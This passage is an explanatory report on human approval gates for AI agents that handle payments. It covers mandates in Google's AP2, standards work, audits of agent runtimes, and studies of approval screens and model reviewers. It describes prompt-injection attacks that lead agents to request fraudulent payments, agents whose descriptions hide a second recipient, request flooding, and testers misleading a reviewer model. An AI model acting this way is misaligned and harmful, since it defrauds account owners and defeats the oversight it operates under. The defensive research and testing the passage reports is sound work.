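Ganesan's description leaves two gaps that matter for payments. First, the bank issues an access token after checking the approval, but the design doesn't require that token to be limited to the approved payment. The bank should write the payee and amount into the token and accept it only once. Second, the summary on the phone comes from a program on the agent's computer, so an attacker with administrator rights there could send a false one. It is safer for the bank's own app to display the order the bank has stored.

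### Expiry and the log

An unused mandate is a risk because people forget what they have authorised. The bookkeeper's mandate lasts a month, and she has to reread the limits before renewing it. For cloud agents, Ganesan proposes that each credential last for a single task. An administrator can also revoke a credential at any time, and the service revokes it if the request counter suggests that the key was copied.

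The authenticator writes a log entry whenever it signs or refuses a request, recording the agent, the mandate, the action and the outcome. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so deleting or changing an old entry breaks the chain. Every request to the service also includes the latest hash, so if an attacker rewrote the whole log, it would no longer match the hashes the service had received.

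A log of signed approvals can't cover everything an agent does. Editing a local file needs no signature, so the authenticator depends on the agent's own runtime to report it. AWS recommends also recording who reviewed each request, when they received it and when they answered. Those times could show, for example, that a bookkeeper approved seven payments in nine seconds, which a list of valid signatures wouldn't.

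### Google's payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), designed for agents that shop, uses two mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the goods in a particular cart, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. Both contain a hash of the merchant-signed cart, so neither works for a different cart.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls the screen where the buyer gives consent the "Trusted Surface" and forbids a language model from running it. The protocol has two modes:

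| | Buyer present | Buyer absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer approves | The finished cart and its price | Limits for a later purchase |
| Who signs for the final cart | The buyer, or a trusted company that provides the agent | The agent |
| What merchants and payment companies check | The signatures and the match with the cart | Also whether the cart is within the limits |
| Did a person agree to this exact purchase? | Yes | No |

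When the buyer will be absent at the time of purchase, they first approve "open" mandates, which contain the limits and name the agent's public key. Once the agent has found something to buy, it signs "closed" mandates for the cart with its own key and sends both sets to be checked. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish.

AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting a second open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one. This rule is meant to stop it from approving several carts under one permission. A compromised agent could ignore the rule, so the companies that receive mandates also have to track what the agent has already used.

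### A valid signature and a bad purchase

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogue 48 threats to the second version of AP2 and rate eight as high risk. They argue that valid signatures don't show that a purchase reflects what the user wanted, because an attacker can influence the agent before anyone signs. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own.

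In one attack, a user wants a camera that should cost 50 dollars. The merchant's terms and a manipulated tool lead the agent to draft an open mandate with a maximum of 80 dollars and no restriction on who receives the money. The approval screen describes both as room for checkout costs, and the user agrees. The merchant then charges 80 dollars for the same camera, with every signature valid and the price within the limit.

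Aviv and colleagues recommend that the screen show the exact maximum and state plainly when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee. It should also reject a maximum above the limit the user set. That check works only if the user's limit reaches the screen by a route the agent can't change.

Another of their attacks targets step-up authentication. The agent can attach data about a payment's risk, and in Google's sample code no party checks where the data came from. A fraudster with a stolen card number runs an agent that reports a low risk and claims the cardholder has already completed an extra check. The payment processor accepts the claim and skips the real check. A bank should accept such a claim only with a signature from the organisation that performed the check.

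*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), which examines agent payments from cryptocurrency wallets, concludes that what a wallet signs must limit the recipient, the total amount and the time of execution. Leaving out any of the three gives an agent considerable freedom. For example, if a signed mandate limits the recipient and the time and caps each payment at 500 euros but sets no limit on the total, an agent that pays once a minute can send 30,000 euros in an hour.

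A mandate with all three limits can still name a forger's account if the agent copied the account number from a forged invoice. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes mandates as strong evidence of the facts signed in them, but not of whether the cart matched the person's request. For supplier payments above 500 euros, the bookkeeper should approve the final payment details, as in AP2's buyer-present mode, and the bank should compare the account with those used in earlier payments.

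### Work at NIST, the IETF and the FIDO Alliance

No finished standard covers the whole process, from identifying an AI agent to getting a person's approval for its actions. NIST's work is still at an early stage. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, offers a summary of the comments on its February concept paper on the project page *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites further feedback as it releases new material.

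The IETF has several drafts in progress, which Ganesan compares:

- **AIMS** combines existing standards for identifying software, granting permissions and sharing security alerts. It doesn't tie an agent's key to a device or to a person's passkey.
- **ID-JAG** lets a company's login service decide which applications an agent may reach. The Model Context Protocol already uses it for companies that manage access centrally.
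- **AAuth** gives each agent a signing key, which it uses for every request.
- **Condition-bounded credentials** keep a key in a computer's security chip and allow its use only while a verified user is present.

The last of these comes closest to requiring a human, but being at the computer doesn't show that a person has agreed to a payment. It also doesn't suit an agent that runs in a data centre while its owner is elsewhere.

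The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, announced work on agents in April. According to FIDO Alliance (2026), a new group is studying how people can delegate to agents without sharing their passwords or keys. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at launch. The alliance's payments group is developing specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. In September, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still had to establish open standards for agents.

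### What companies can use now

Companies can already buy or build parts of the design. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service lets a developer make an agent pause before it calls a function. The service passes the function's name and values to the developer's application, which asks the user to agree, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of the call. Amazon leaves the approval screen to the application, and a developer who puts a "Yes" button in a window the agent can operate will fail the first part of the test.

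For longer processes, AWS's workflow service, Step Functions, pauses the work and gives an approval application a token, which the application sends back when the reviewer decides. The agent must not be able to obtain that token or call the approval application as a reviewer.

FusionAuth, which sells login software, added token exchange for agents in version 1.70. Under the token exchange standard, an access token can identify both the user and the agent acting for her. This helps a bank tell the two apart, but doesn't show that the user is present. PayPal says that trust in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) currently depends on signed mandates and lists of approved participants. It assigns responsibility for a payment to the user, merchant or card issuer, and never to the agent.

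Biometrics companies are also entering this market. Burt (2026), in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*, reports that Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents. McConvey (2026), in *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, reports that iProov has proposed a protocol in which a provider states that a person was present and gave approval, and that statement is tied to one machine-readable action. A buyer should apply the same test to these products and ask where the fingerprint or face check takes place and who writes the description of the action.

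### When nobody answers

If the agent submits the 4,800-euro payment at three in the morning, the bank should hold it as a draft. The bank must never treat a lack of response as approval, because an attacker could then submit payments while the bookkeeper is asleep. If she is ill the next day, the request can go to the director. The company has to choose that substitute in advance, because the agent could otherwise choose an accomplice.

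The bank should also recheck a held payment before sending it. By the time someone approves it, the bookkeeper may have paid the invoice by hand or the supplier may have withdrawn the invoice.

Blocking an agent's action until a person approves it can be riskier than letting it proceed. An agent that monitors a company's servers might find a database leaking customer records at night, and waiting until morning for approval would make the damage worse. The company can authorise one limited response in advance, such as disconnecting that database from the internet, which staff can undo later. Deleting the database should still require a person's approval.

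### Standing permission

Approving the same rent payment every month adds little protection, so the bookkeeper could approve a year of payments at once. Kodathala and colleagues' rules require such an approval to specify every detail of the action, except those it explicitly leaves open within a limit, and to set a maximum number of uses and an expiry date. For rent of 1,200 euros, the approval would specify the landlord's account and allow one payment a month, at most twelve times. An agent that misused this approval could pay out at most 14,400 euros, and only to the landlord.

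AWS warns against "wildcard" grants, which approve every future operation of one type. With a grant to "pay suppliers", the agent would no longer need the bookkeeper's approval for payments she is supposed to check. AWS also recommends either barring standing permission for the riskiest operations or having someone reconfirm it at set intervals. A grant to pay rent should end if the landlord's account number changes, because the bookkeeper never approved payments to the new account.

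### Agents that delegate to other agents

The bookkeeper's agent might hand invoice matching to a second agent, which might use a third. Otsuka and colleagues found in April that OAuth handles a single handover well, but that no deployed standard can verify a whole chain of them. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents.

Under Ganesan's rule, each handover may only narrow the permissions. The second agent gets its own key and a mandate that can't include more services or actions, last longer or accept weaker key protection than the first agent's. The new mandate should also keep every requirement for human approval, for which the rule has no separate provision.

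When an agent delegates permission to spend money, the delegated limits can add up to more than its own limit, even if none exceeds it individually. For example, if an agent that may spend 2,000 euros allows three others to spend 2,000 each, together they could spend 6,000 unless the bank's running total covers them all.

When the third agent needs approval for a large payment, the request should go to the bookkeeper. If the second agent could approve it in her place, an attacker who controlled that agent could approve anything the third agent requested.

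### The argument for a human gate

This kind of gate works the same way whether the agent is following a planted instruction, misreading an invoice or deliberately pursuing a goal its owner never gave it. In each case the bank waits for a signature that the agent can't make. The company doesn't have to work out the agent's goals or trust its explanation, which is useful because nobody can yet do either reliably.

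This protection covers only the operations on the list, and only while the agent can't bypass the approval step. A malicious agent could still misuse the small payments it is allowed to send without approval. It could also manipulate the approver, for example by attaching a persuasive note to a false invoice, so the bookkeeper shouldn't rely on the agent's summary of a payment.

### Speed, cost and understanding

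Otsuka and colleagues object that asking for consent on a person's phone can't keep up with autonomous agents. That is true if every action needs approval. An agent that acts once a second would make 28,800 requests in an eight-hour day, while a person who spends 30 seconds on each can review 960. The bookkeeper has to approve only 13 actions a week, so her agent can do nearly all its work without waiting. Human approval is poorly suited to work where high-stakes actions must happen within seconds, such as automated trading. Such work needs fixed limits and an automatic stop instead.

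At one minute each, her approvals take about 11 hours a year, which is little time to spend protecting a company that regularly sends thousands of euros. Building the system takes more work, because the bank and the accounting service have to check mandates and store approvals. A small company can't do that for them, but it can choose a bank whose app already shows each payment and requires a fresh signature, and give the agent permission only to draft payments.

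The hardest objection to answer is that the approver may not understand the action. The bookkeeper can compare a payee and an amount with an invoice, but if her agent asks to run a 200-line script on the accounting server, her signature shows only that she agreed. AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences. But a compromised agent can write convincing reasoning, so the screen should first show facts from a source the agent can't change, and label the agent's explanation as untrusted.

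Someone who understands the script should review it, in this case the server's administrator. If nobody at the company can tell what it would do, the agent should first run it on a copy of the server, so the administrator can inspect the changes before approving the same script for the real server.

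## Testing whether the requirement holds

A bank can require the bookkeeper's key and PIN for every large payment, but a software fault may still let one through without them. The most direct way to find such a fault is to try to get a payment past the gate. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues tried this on agent software, on payment and tool protocols, and on a gate of their own. They sorted faults by whether they occur in what the approver sees, what her device signs, or what the software then executes.

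### The ASU gateway

Their own gate is ASU (Agent Step-Up), an open-source gateway that runs on a different machine from the agent. It handles a payment as follows:

1. The agent sends the gateway the payment details and may add an explanation.
2. The gateway stores the details and applies its rules, which allow the payment, refuse it or require approval.
3. If the rules require approval, the gateway gives the agent only a reference number.
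4. The user opens the gateway's page on a phone. The gateway builds the approval screen from the stored details and puts the agent's explanation in a closed box labelled as untrusted.
5. The user's passkey signs a challenge that includes a digest of the payment.
6. The agent returns with the reference number, and the gateway makes the stored payment once.

The software adds only a few milliseconds, so nearly all the delay is spent waiting for the person to respond. The gateway can also run in eight other modes, most of which leave out one protection. In one, the approval screen shows only the agent's own description. Running the same attacks in every mode shows how much each protection contributes.

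### The audit of ten agent runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues also audited the approval step in ten agent runtimes, the software for running agents. They tested nine and read the code of the tenth. Some audit entries rest on judgement, so the table counts only the approval mechanisms they could measure.

| Question | Mechanisms measured | Passed | Partly passed | Failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
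| Does the runtime execute exactly what the person approved? | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Does each approval work only once? | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Does the runtime limit a flood of requests? | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The OpenAI Agents SDK, the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK and one mechanism in Microsoft's AutoGen passed the first test. Google's ADK partly passed. LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and one mechanism in CrewAI failed, although the CrewAI fault was minor.

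The five partial results in the second row all occur because the approvals have no expiry or one-time number of their own. Only the runtime's saved state shows that an approval has already been used, so single use is only as reliable as that state. On flooding, five of the runtimes let a model raise 20 approval requests in a single turn.

No runtime appears to produce a signed record that an outsider could check. A developer can add some of the missing protections, but a company that buys an agent shouldn't assume that the developer has added them.

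Testers shouldn't assume that an update has fixed a known fault. One researcher had reported that versions of Agno up to 3.0.9 could execute something other than what the person approved. Kodathala and colleagues found the same fault in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the latest release they tested.

Most of the successful attacks on the protocols exploited faults in what the approver sees. With the Model Context Protocol's forms, a payment of 10 and a payment of 10,000 to a different account produced identical approval requests. Under the protocol's existing rules, developers are supposed to use a web page for payments instead of a form. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) rejected every altered payment in the tests, but its sample approval screen could show two different payees identically.

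### Testing what the approver sees

Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of the approval screen using AgentDojo, a public set of tasks containing planted instructions meant to redirect an agent. They replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and a planted one. In each, the agent described the user's task but requested the planted operation. They counted an attack as successful only if the planted operation appeared in a simulated record of payments, messages and files, regardless of what the agent reported.

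Two simulated approvers judged the requests. One compared everything on the screen with the task, and the other accepted the agent's description as true whenever it was visible. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| What the screen showed | Approver who compares | Approver who believes the agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| The agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| The actual operation, with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
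| The actual operation, without the explanation | 3% | 5% |
| Only the payee and amount | 5% | 18% |

When the first approver saw a screen built from the actual operation, the success rate in the banking tasks fell from 67% to zero. The remaining 3% across all tasks were operations that the rules allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. The better screen didn't help the second approver until the gateway removed the agent's explanation. For payments, where the facts fit on one screen, the bank should therefore leave the explanation out.

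The 3% is a best case because the first approver already had a copy of the correct screen, while a bookkeeper has only an invoice and her memory.

### Language models as approvers

Some companies already have a language model approve agents' actions. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 models from nine vendors to approve or refuse 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that might look suspicious. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the actual operation. The weakest model's refusal rate rose from 13% to 90%.

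One request was to email a report to the user's boss, but the agent had added a second recipient and omitted them from its description. All 15 models approved the request when they saw only the description and refused it when the screen listed both recipients. Better judgement couldn't have caught the problem from the description, because it gave no sign of the second recipient.

The better screen also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none before. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. It used placeholder text instead of real messages and files, and the models objected to sending it. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. At 16%, a model checking the bookkeeper's 13 weekly approvals would wrongly stop two a week, and at 2%, about one a month. Her ordinary payments should cause fewer false alarms than the test requests,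 which were chosen to look suspicious.

### What didn't help

Moving the approval to a second device made no measurable difference. A trustworthy screen on the agent's own computer performed as well as the phone in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and approver, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. But none of the experiments let an attacker control the computer's display, which is the main danger a phone protects against. The finding therefore applies only when the computer's screen can be trusted.

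Even with limits on the number of requests, flooding the simulated approver succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, because each request that got through was another chance for the approver to make a mistake.

In one attack, the attacker tried to message a new recipient after the user had approved similar messages to someone else. Offering standing permission cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the approver checked the main details, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver often approved without reading, because one careless approval also covered later requests.

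Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an approver who became more careless with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked about everything and in 62% when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, but most of those successes were operations that no longer needed approval. The ranking of the three policies depends on how quickly the approver is assumed to grow careless, so these results can't be used to decide how often a bank should ask.

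No people took part in these experiments. The simulated approvers' error rates are assumptions, such as a 20% chance of missing a change in the first part of an email address. The results can show whether a design makes an attack impossible, but not how often a bookkeeper would catch one.

### A test with 80 people

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval screens on people, focusing on operations that look harmless by themselves. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. A planted instruction gets the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and a few steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so even an accurate screen for this last step shows nothing wrong.

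Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the operation | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence on the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

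The last screen would tell the user that the attachment contains the full invoice rows. It seems to have helped people decide better and faster than the log, but only 20 people used each screen. After adjustment, the difference in unsafe approvals between the last two screens could range from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. The last screen also did no better than the log when the problem depended on several linked earlier steps.

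Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were unpaid and had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a bookkeeper would be. But half of their requests were unsafe, which probably made them more suspicious than someone who sees one fraudulent payment a year.

Software can also block such requests before anyone sees them. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that recorded where each file's contents came from and stopped anything that broke the user's instruction. With one agent, it cut the harmful operations carried out in 120 runs from 52 to 6, while harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. When the monitor's records were incomplete, far fewer harmless tasks were completed, because the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't check.

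### Whether a machine can approve

Despite their high scores, language models cannot replace the human approver in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Under its approval design, adopted in June 2026, a model may give advice, but its output never counts as a human's approval. The toolkit's software enforced this rule when Kodathala and colleagues tested it. PromptRiskDB's *Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions* similarly says that other agents may assist with the review, but a person should make the final decision.

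OpenAI and Anthropic let a model review actions that their coding agents would otherwise have to ask the user to approve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. Its coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can reach. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to proceed after four of the refusals, so it interrupted the user three times instead of 720.

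The case for this arrangement is that manual approval often fails in practice. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. Such a command can do almost anything. OpenAI's documentation calls automatic review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it applies only to actions that already needed approval.

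In tests with invented cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions in which the agent went further than the user wanted. It stopped 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions to run outside code, reveal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the test also included deleting or altering data. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the extra misses to cases that weren't serious enough to block. They also warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that it can't be relied on to catch an agent that hides its intentions.

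One side wants an approval to catch harmful requests, and the other wants it to show that the account's owner agreed. A model may spot harmful requests better than a tired person does, but even a perfect model can't show the owner's agreement. It should therefore be able to stop the 4,800 euros but not release them. The log should also record a model's review separately from the bookkeeper's signature, so that an auditor doesn't mistake one for the other.

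### Ten acceptance tests

A company can check its gate with the tests below before relying on it. The tests use the bookkeeper's limits, so another company would substitute its own.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Old login | Sends a 4,800-euro payment ten minutes after the last login, then renews the access token and tries again | The bank refuses both times and asks for a new login |
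| Missing verification flag | Approves a payment with a response that shows a touch but no PIN | The bank refuses it, although the signature is valid |
| Changed detail | Approves a payment, then has the agent request it with one digit of the account number changed | The bank reports a mismatch and pays nothing (ASU returns `409 effect_mismatch`) |
| Reused approval | Submits one approved payment twice at the same moment, and again an hour later | The bank pays once |
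| Split payment | Starts from an empty seven-day total and sends ten payments of 480 euros | Four go through, and the other six wait for fresh authentication |
| Burst of requests | Has the agent submit 20 different large payments in a minute | The phone shows no more than three requests, and the bank holds the rest and alerts someone |
| False description | Has the agent describe a payment to Keller Print while requesting one to another account | The screen shows the account that the bank would pay and marks it as new |
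| Recovery call | Phones the help desk as the bookkeeper, with correct personal details, and reports a lost key | The help desk suspends the key but issues no replacement until the software has recorded every check |
| New approver | Uses the agent's credential to register a passkey for an approver who has none | The service refuses, because the agent has no enrolment code from the director |
| Absent approver | Submits a payment at three in the morning and leaves the request unanswered | The payment stays a draft, and the request goes to the substitute whom the company chose in advance |

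A system that refused every operation would pass nearly all of these tests, so the tester should also correctly approve an ordinary payment and confirm that it goes through.

The tester should judge each result by the bank's record of payments, as Kodathala and colleagues did with their simulated record. An error message on the agent's screen doesn't prove that no money moved. The payment tests should also cover every route into the system, not just the website.

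A small company can't run most of these tests on a live bank. It can ask the bank for a test account or for the bank's own test results, and run the remaining tests on the accounting service. The recovery call needs written permission from the company and from any contractor that runs the help desk, but the staff who answer the phone shouldn't know about it in advance. The Agno result is a good reason to repeat all the tests after each major update.

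### What to watch in daily use

Acceptance tests can't show whether the bookkeeper still reads the screen six months later. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends tracking how long requests wait and, for each reviewer, how many they approve per hour, how long they look at each one, and how often they override the agent or pass a request to someone else. A company should set a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

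An approval after one second is a warning sign, but a long delay doesn't prove that anyone was reading. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, they approved more of it, yet their reviews took longer, perhaps because requests were piling up. The bank's app should therefore time each review from when the bookkeeper opens the request, and separately record how long the request waited before that.

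Planted test requests, like the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, give better evidence. Reid and colleagues suggest mixing known errors into the normal stream of requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also suggest having someone judge past requests without time pressure, then comparing those decisions with the ones made under normal conditions. For the bookkeeper, a planted request could be a payment to Keller Print with a wrong account number. The bank must mark the stored order so that it can never be paid, even if she approves it.

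Testing one person takes a long time. Suppose a bookkeeper gets one planted request a month and refuses all 12 in a year. Someone who missed 22% of such requests would still have a 5% chance of refusing all 12, so the company can't rule out a miss rate that high. With one request a week, a perfect year would rule out miss rates above about 6% at the same level of confidence. A bank that ran the test with 1,000 willing customers could find out within a month whether its approval screen works, but not whether this bookkeeper reads it.

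The person who approves requests should know that the company plants test requests, but not when. If she approves one, the company should first check what the screen showed her and how many other requests she handled that day. If the screen didn't highlight a wrong account number, the bank can fix that, which will probably help more than telling her to be careful.
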